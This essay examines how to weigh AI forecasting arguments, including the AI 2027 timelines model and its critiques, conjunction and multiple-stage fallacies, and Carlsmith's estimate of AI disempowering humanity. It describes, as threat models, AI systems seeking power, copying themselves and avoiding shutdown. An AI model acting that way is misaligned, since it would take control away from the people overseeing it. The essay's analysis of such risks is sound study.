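All three accounts fit the same history. Yudkowsky's equation dy/dt = e^y is a version of the second row, with y as the total time researchers have spent thinking. It reaches infinity at a finite date because of a modeling choice that the data on chips didn't determine.

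Yudkowsky preferred thinking time on causal grounds, since researchers design chips and the movement of the planets doesn't. That is a good reason to reject pure calendar time, but it is also consistent with the mixed account. He said that if physical work was the real limit, one should instead use a curve for the speed of sensors and robot arms, and he didn't present the scenario as realistic.

The growing number of researchers needed for each doubling rules out one simple account, in which every doubling takes the same number of researcher-hours. It doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's account, in which progress depends on how long people have been thinking, because the extra researchers didn't change that. He thinks that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

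He did propose an experiment in which Intel's engineers would have to use computers from 1998, or would receive sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change by only about a month either way. This experiment would test whether faster tools speed up research, but not whether faster researchers do. Nobody could run researchers at a different speed in 2008, so Hanson's advice to test the idea on nearby cases was hard to follow.

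### How many new assumptions are too many?

Hanson replied that he relied on growth theory, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing with data, and that Yudkowsky mostly asked people to believe new ideas of his own. Yudkowsky then asked whether chips would have improved faster than they did if the computers of 1970 could already run a human-level researcher at human speed. He also asked which tested model gives the answer.

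Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper, which used one of the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky read it and objected that its machine workers get cheaper as chips improve but never think faster than humans. Despite its good record, the growth model left out what they were arguing about.

Yudkowsky then pointed out that Hanson had added new assumptions to a standard model and still regarded it as a tested approach. He asked how many he could add before his own model stopped qualifying. He also asked Hanson to state the criterion openly and apply it to every model, not only those whose conclusions Hanson disliked.

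Hanson answered that the simplest models use a single quantity for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky objected that having a hundred times as many people isn't like having a hundred times as much time. Hanson then agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately. But he never said how much someone can change a tested model before it counts as untested.

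The demand was fair, and neither man's model meets a strict version of it. Economists have tested whether cheaper labour raises output, but not whether one number can represent labour when machines think a thousand times faster than people. The regular doubling of chips is well established, but its dependence on thinking time is not. It is more useful to ask of each part of a model whether the forecast depends on it and whether anyone has tested it under similar conditions.

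Hanson made a stronger point in another post, about business plans that forecast slow growth followed by a sudden takeoff. An entrepreneur might find that many models of demand all predict either very slow or very fast growth, and argue that even a 0.1% chance of very fast growth justifies investing a million dollars. If success would bring $5 billion, the expected return is $5 million. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, so the true chance may be far below 0.1%. Yudkowsky answered that companies like Google do exist. Their existence shows that such growth is possible, but investors also need to know how often it happens.

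### Why scorers disagree about who was right

In 2023 a reviewer went through the debate and its later additions, about 700 pages, looking for predictions that events had since tested. For each one, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

Yudkowsky was more accurate about Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising, and slightly more accurate about whether AI would arrive before computer emulations of human brains. Hanson was more accurate about whether AI systems could share what they had learned, whether improvements would spread between projects, and how much computing power would matter. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, but AI progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done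 a little better, and that his preference for tested ideas had held up well.

Readers disputed even some of the clear cases. The reviewer judged Hanson right about sharing because engineers often reuse parts of one neural network in another. Other readers sided with Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch and because averaging two networks generally works only if they started from the same point. On computing power, one reader thought researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's research papers than from today's chips.

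The reviewer left open whether AI needs the knowledge that humans have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, which fits Yudkowsky's view that it doesn't. Language models fit Hanson's opposing view better, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing. The relative importance of these examples depends on the kind of system you think will lead to more general AI.

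The scoring is underconstrained too, because neither man had said exactly what would count as being wrong, and scorers weigh the topics differently. The result, three to two, is also the closest possible with five clear predictions and no ties. None of the five is about the main question, whether AI that improves itself will cause explosive growth, so the score is very little evidence about who was right on that.

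### AI 2027 and its curves

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project also released a model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the coding at an AI company much faster and more cheaply than its human engineers.

The simpler version of the model uses time horizons, a measure developed by METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model begins in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. The doubling time stays constant on the exponential curve, while on the superexponential curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

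The two main forecasters disagreed about what horizon a superhuman coder would need. One chose a month and a half of work, and the other, Eli Lifland, chose ten years. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the middle settings give these waiting times, before any allowance for AI speeding up the research:

| Curve | Time to reach 1.5 months | Time to reach 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
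| Superexponential | 29 months | 37 months |

Raising the threshold eightyfold adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one. On the superexponential curve, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. This would be true even if AI systems had started with a horizon of a nanosecond in 2025, so the date hardly depends on how capable AI is now. The forecasters gave this curve a probability of 40–45%.

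A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code and published a long critique. Titotal found no good reason for choosing this curve over the many others that also grow faster than an exponential, or for the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain. The curve called exponential was no longer exponential once the model added the effect of AI on research. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that research had sped up since 2022 by much more than one of the forecasters believed.

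The authors preferred a more elaborate version, which also used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They fitted a curve to its scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans. But the simulation used dates the forecasters entered themselves instead of the result of that fit. Lifland said the fit had informed those dates.

### Six stories about eleven data points

titotal's most important argument doesn't depend on any mistake in the code. METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data closely. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

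titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about why it fits the data and why we might ignore the points it misses:

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
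| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at about ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these and doesn't think they are equally likely. We therefore can't count the rows and say that a superhuman coder has a one-in-six chance of never arriving. The table only shows that the fit does very little to choose between this year and never, so a forecaster who gives a narrow range needs some other reason for it.

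Later events count against the top two rows. In August 2026, when both curves should have passed the lower threshold, the AI Futures Project was still forecasting the automation of coding as a future event. But a defender of either curve could keep it and raise the threshold, which makes the curves very hard to refute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or even whether any finite one would.

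### Is the least bad model good enough?

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. They said even someone who was very confident that time horizons wouldn't grow superexponentially should give this more than a 10% chance, if they accepted the rest of the model.

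They defended the curve by arguing that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, because long tasks don't need many extra skills. titotal replied that with the model's middle settings, AI would go from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump when there would hardly be time to train a new system. This seems a serious problem for the far end of the curve. It matters less if ten years of work is already enough, because the model stops using the curve there.

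They also argued that some important factors can't yet be tested against data, and that leaving them out would be worse than estimating them. They described the model as the least bad one available. Publishing it let people see where the dates came from and gave critics like titotal something to correct. These are good reasons to publish a model, but a reader can't use them to judge how much to believe it, because the best available model may still be mostly guesswork.

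One reader complained that the equations had misled people about what the evidence was. If thoughtful people with a good record feel that AI will automate coding soon, that is some evidence, but a trend backed by solid data that points to the same date is different and possibly much stronger evidence. If forecasters adjust the equations until the output feels right, the model and the feeling are largely the same evidence and shouldn't be counted twice. Another reader defended the model for a more modest purpose, as a check that its authors' views didn't conflict with existing trends.

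Lifland agreed that how much depended on the forecasters' choices should have been more prominent in the write-up. He had hesitated to add a warning because some readers might conclude that the forecast was useless. He also said that the work had changed his mind and Kokotajlo's, so the model wasn't just a record of what they already believed.

The complaint is most convincing about a graph that the team had publicised. The graph looked like the model's forecast, but it came from a simpler calculation in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last. When new AI systems landed on the line, they seemed to give the model weak support. Lifland later said that they would have been slightly above the line on a correct graph. That would have slightly favoured short forecasts, but it wouldn't have matched the model's prediction.

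titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on the model. Some readers asked what they should use instead, since a person who ignores the model is still relying on some picture of the future, even if it is only that next year will be like this one. Others answered that a bad model can be worse than none, and gave the example of an economics paper on government debt that politicians used to justify spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. One reader suggested using a wide range of models and giving this one very little weight.

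titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. A writer on AI governance replied that such plans may not exist in politics, where the best thing to do if AI transforms the world in three years is very different from the best thing to do if it takes thirty.

A flawed model is good enough for a decision if every reasonable rival model would lead to the same choice. Suppose a government could spend $1 million on preparations that would save $10 million if superhuman coders arrive by 2028. The preparations are worth it if the probability of that is above 10%. One model gives 40% and another gives 15%, so the government should go ahead whichever is right. If the preparations cost $3 million, they are worth it only above 30%, so the government should go ahead under the first model but not the second.

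### What moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since 2025, but the dates aren't directly comparable because they are for different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers.

| Revision | What changed | Main source of the change |
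|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Median dates for a superhuman coder became 2029 and 2030 in the two versions of the model | New equations |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Mostly new measurements |
| August 2026 | Forecasts became slightly earlier | New methods as well as new data |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher became likely in 2027 | New measurements |

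In mid-2025 the dates moved by a year or more because Lifland had rewritten the part of the model that describes how AI speeds up research. AI itself had hardly changed. Anyone using the earlier dates could reasonably have concluded that uncertainty about the equations made those dates uncertain by at least that much.

The team also compared the story with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But two months after the first result, they moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons, three from METR's data and one from judgement. The two findings are consistent because the team's own median dates had by then moved well beyond 2027, so progress could be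 slower than in the story and still faster than they had come to expect.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of estimating when AI would automate coding. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up software engineers. Both differ in structure from the old method, because they don't require deciding what time horizon is enough. The estimated dates barely moved, which suggests that they didn't depend heavily on the old method. But the same people chose the settings for all the methods, so the agreement isn't independent.

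Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and worked out that by November AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

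One response is to keep only the simulated futures that match the new measurement. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. But the model gave that measurement only a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt the model. If someone was 80% confident in its structure and thought that some other structure would have given the result a 15% chance, their confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.15), or about 52%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model was wrong and came to no firm conclusion.

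The new forecast draws on the filtered model and on extrapolations of several recent trends, including AI's skill at choosing what research to do, the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, and the share of tasks that AI performs. The extrapolations give dates from about July 2027 to mid-2028. They are a better basis for the forecast than the filtered model because each is simple enough for a reader to check. But they depend heavily on recent data from one company, so an unusual year at Anthropic could skew most of them at once.

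*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects some of the different conclusions other people drew from the same report. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain sceptical. METR's number moved some forecasts a long way, but people still had to choose a model to turn it into a date.

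### If the forecast comes true

The November update states in its title that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all". If it does, AI 2027 will deserve credit for taking that year seriously when most people didn't. But an explosion in 2027 would be much weaker evidence for the superexponential curve, because several models with rival structures now predict the same year. If the curve had given 2027 a probability of 40% and a simple extension of recent trends had given it 25%, an explosion that year would multiply the odds in favor of the curve over the simple extension by only 1.6. A later explosion wouldn't refute the curve, because the threshold might have been set too low.

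To test the curve, we would have to look at its shape. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, six doublings of equal length take 27 months, and six that each take 10% less time than the last take 21. With noisy measurements, it could easily take two years to tell the two patterns apart. Even if we found that doublings were getting faster, the cause might be AI speeding up the research, which the model includes separately.

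We could separate the two accounts by plotting time horizons against the effective computing power behind each system instead of the date. If AI only makes research faster, companies will reach each level of effective computing power sooner, but the horizon at that level will stay the same. If long tasks do get easier to master, the curve will bend upwards on this graph too. Yudkowsky raised the same issue about Moore's law when he asked what the trend is a function of.

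### Finding a test that separates the rivals

METR's result can serve as an example of how to do this in practice. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report about the findings, the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. Someone who wants to know what this implies could proceed as follows:

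1. List the rivals, including at least one dull one. AI may be speeding up research more and more as it takes over more of the work. Or Anthropic may have found a new training method that gave it a single boost. Or the scoring may exaggerate the change, since METR's estimate depends on assumptions about how hard the tests were.
2. Remove details that no prediction depends on. For this purpose it doesn't matter which training method gave the boost.
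3. Find where the predictions differ. If AI is taking over more of the work, next year's rise should be well above 29 points. After a single boost, it should fall back towards 15. If the scoring is at fault, other measures, such as the time it takes to finish a standard research project, should show little change.
4. Write down how likely each result is under each rival before looking. This stops people from deciding afterwards that their favourite account predicted whatever happened.
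5. Check there, and update.

Suppose someone gives the three accounts equal probabilities, and puts the chance of a rise of more than 35 points at 60% if AI is taking over more of the work, 10% if there was a single boost, and 20% if the scoring is at fault. If the rise turns out to be 40 points, the probability that AI is taking over more of the work goes from 33% to 67%. A rise of 29 points might be almost equally likely under two of the accounts. It should then hardly change their relative odds, and the standard research project would be a better way to distinguish them.

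## Allow for persuasive detail, long chains and errors in the argument

After comparing the rival accounts, people still have to turn them into a probability, and they make predictable mistakes in doing so. They can overestimate how likely an outcome is because the story about it is detailed, or greatly underestimate a risk because they have divided it into many steps.

### Why detailed stories persuade

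In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the two events together seem about three times as probable as the suspension alone.

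Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, 85% of students thought that Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination at college, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky cites a similar experiment in which 68% of people thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers.

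Later experiments show that the size of the effect depends on how researchers ask the question. In 2010 Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that fewer people made the mistake about Linda when they could earn a little money for the right answer, and fewer still when they could talk it over with others. A 2021 replication by Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues found that the mistake persisted with clearer wording and with questions about numbers of people instead of probabilities, though some critics had thought either change would make it disappear.

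People who read a scenario about AI are more like the forecasters than the students, because they see only the detailed version and can't compare it with a shorter one. AI 2027 describes many dated events involving named actors, and the chance that all of them happen as written is tiny. That doesn't count against the general claim that AI will soon take over AI research, but a reader who finds that claim more convincing after reading the story should check whether any of the details came with evidence.

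The same story can also support opposite conclusions. In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a critic of AI risk arguments describes a parable from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in which alchemists keep trying to make gold from lead, although the king will execute anyone who fails. The critic took the gold to stand for godlike AI that companies keep promising but can't make. In the book, it stands for AI that shares human goals.

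### Imagining an outcome, or failing to

Shortly before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, although imagining a result gave them no information about the voters. In 1991 Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments in which people imagined or explained an outcome. He concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis when a task requires them to treat it as true temporarily, partly because they start to interpret the evidence in terms of that hypothesis. Explaining the opposite outcome as well usually weakens the effect. Most of these experiments were small and took place before researchers routinely registered their plans in advance, so we know more about the direction of the effect than about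 its size.

People do a task of this kind whenever they read a sketch of an AI catastrophe or a detailed account of AI curing diseases and making everybody rich.

People can also underestimate a risk because they find it hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Imagining it made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver.

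A 1978 experiment shows how easily people overlook causes that a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave one group a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems", to which the group assigned about 8% of cases. A second group saw the same list without several of the main causes. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

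Extinction from AI may be missing from some experts' lists in the same way. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that many machine learning researchers don't treat it as a real possibility, even if they give a number when surveyed. If so, their low estimates partly reflect what they are used to considering. That is a reason to ask how they arrived at those estimates, though the estimates could still be right.

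Listing more cases can correct this mistake or create a new one. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler reported that students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of above 90%. But when the researchers divided unnatural causes in the same way, the total rose from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of below 10%. Lists can also lower estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease.

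### Carlsmith's six premises

Dividing an argument into steps is a natural defence against a persuasive story, because the reader has to examine each part. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the worry that AI systems will permanently take power from humans by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
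|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
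| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of six probabilities is very sensitive to the numbers chosen. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 90% each give 53%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 it had risen above 10%.

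Such a chain is easy to update incorrectly. Someone who now considers the first premise certain and leaves the other numbers alone gets 7.9%. But if these systems arrive decades before 2070, people will have less time to learn how to make them safe, so the third premise should probably become more likely too. Raising its probability from 40% to 60% gives 12%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to just under 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this case to explain Yudkowsky's criticism that people can make almost anything look improbable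 by dividing it into enough stages.

One cause is that people don't fully account for the earlier stages having happened when they estimate the later ones. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than Silver thought, which improves the odds for the fifth. For an AI example with invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 95% chance if AI companies are careless and a 65% chance if they are careful. If the two cases are equally likely, each step has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all six is 41%, not the 26% you get by multiplying six 80% chances together. Once five steps have happened, the companies are probably careless, and the sixth step has a 91% chance.

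Dependence between steps can also lower the product of their probabilities. Carlsmith expects that a disaster costing over a trillion dollars would lead to new laws, recalls and perhaps bans. These responses would make the next step, from disaster to permanent loss of control, less likely than if nobody reacted.

A chain may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second premise. He therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

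People also hesitate to give very high probabilities to individual steps. Suppose someone gives a step 80%, then divides it into four smaller steps and gives each a confident-sounding 90%. The product is only 66%. Each small step would need almost 95% to get back to 80%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding steps.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method, but Kaufman (2016) disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replies that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that businesses successfully use the method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something. Kaufman is right that the mathematics is sound, but a business can count how many people get through each stage,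 and nobody has such counts for Carlsmith's premises.

Psychologists have also accused people of the opposite mistake, failing to multiply the probabilities of independent events. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people do this. In everyday life, success at one stage often makes success at the next more likely, so the habit may be more sensible than it looks in an experiment.

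A similar trick can make a risk look too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the case where any one of several events would be enough to cause the outcome. If someone lists ten independent routes to an AI catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, the chance of at least one happening is about 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, that chance is less than 10%.

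Pessimists can commit the multiple stage fallacy too. In the fictional dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist argues that if two dozen things change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, people won't get all of them right on the first try. The other character asks whether this argument commits the same fallacy. If people have a 90% chance of handling each change, and each success is independent of the others, they have only about an 8% chance of handling all 24. But the successes may not be independent, because one good method might handle most of the changes at once, just as engineers on land can build machines that also work on an aeroplane.

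Carlsmith tried to check for these problems by rewriting his argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a series of claims that things will go well. But by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he had tried to keep the versions consistent, so their agreement isn't much of a test. Giving the short version to people who had never seen the long one would be more informative.

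### When the argument itself may be wrong

However carefully someone estimates the steps, the result assumes that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for a catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a disaster X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

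Serious scientists do make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that a nuclear test called Castle Bravo would release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15, because their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The analysis relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could not have observed anything else, since they would not exist if the Earth had been destroyed.

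Ord and colleagues divide the chance that an argument is sound into the chance that its theory is adequate (T), the chance that its model is adequate if the theory is (M), and the chance that the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Suppose a model of the research loop gives a 60% probability of an intelligence explosion within ten years. A reader might give a 60% chance that growth economics is an adequate theory of AI research, a 50% chance that the model includes the right constraints if so, and a 95% chance that the code is correct. P(A) is then 28.5%. If the reader would put an explosion at 20% in case the argument is unsound, the result is

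0.6 × 0.285 + 0.2 × 0.715 = 0.314, or about 31%

If a sceptic's model is just as unreliable but gives 0.1%, a reader with the same 20% fallback ends up at about 14%. The first model's probability is 600 times the sceptic's, but the reader's two results differ only by a factor of about two.

Ord and colleagues mainly discuss very small probabilities, which the possibility of error almost always raises, but they note that it lowers very large ones in the same way. Someone who is 99% sure of a catastrophe because of one long argument should therefore worry as much about hidden mistakes as someone who is 99.9% sure of safety.

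The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A). It usually isn't zero, because there may be other routes to the same outcome. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes methods for situations like this, where ignorance matters more than chance. Imagine a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6.

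In the research-loop example, 17 percentage points of the reader's 31% come from the case where the model is sound. If we have no idea what happens when it isn't, the probability of an explosion could be anywhere from 17% to 89%. That range is too wide to be a good guide to action, but it shows that almost half of the reader's 31% came from a guess that wasn't based on the model.

### What happens when informed people argue

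Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) explain their estimates to one another for four months. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. This suggests that their disagreement about AI risk did not come mainly from not having heard the other side's arguments.

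The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project on AI alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In 2023 they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

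The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes didn't all come from the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

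The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

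Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median worried participant gave 2045.

Scientists in such projects on other topics don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory applied and when their opponent's did.

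Newcomers are much easier to persuade than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that AI could cause extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 57%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

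Newcomers may have changed their views more because the argument was new to them, or because they were easier to persuade. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, since it had no comparison group. Soares argued for one side, although Kestin raised objections. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to a talk by Soares or by a sceptic and survey them again months later. If the two talks shifted views about equally in opposite directions, the direction of the change would depend mostly on the speaker.

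AI experts who know the arguments better also tend to be more worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found that the least worried were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the concern may have come first. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

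### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compare optimists about existential risk with pessimists. They looked for where each pair of arguments first diverged. About 40% of these disagreements were about causes, such as whether a network of well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Across all AI topics, pessimists used slightly more premises than optimists, and about three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise.

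These results suggest that evidence about causes would be more useful than another debate about values. However, Koçak and colleagues sort premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, with no category for rules about what counts as evidence. A disagreement about such rules would therefore be recorded under another heading or missed.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project disagreed in this way. The worried participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future, but said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in real systems. A sceptic and a worried participant could therefore agree that each step of Carlsmith's argument was plausible and still disagree about whether to act on the product of the steps' probabilities.

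The critic who misread the alchemists wants policy to be based on rigorous studies that have survived scrutiny and replication, and doesn't count stories or models built on guesses as evidence. One commenter replied that doing nothing is also a decision, and that we should shrink very uncertain estimates instead of ignoring them. The critic answered that money not spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits.

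The commenter seems right about belief. Refusing to count a sketch as evidence is itself a judgement that its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The critic's standard makes more sense as a rule for spending money, because paying for coherent stories will soon encourage people to produce many more of them.
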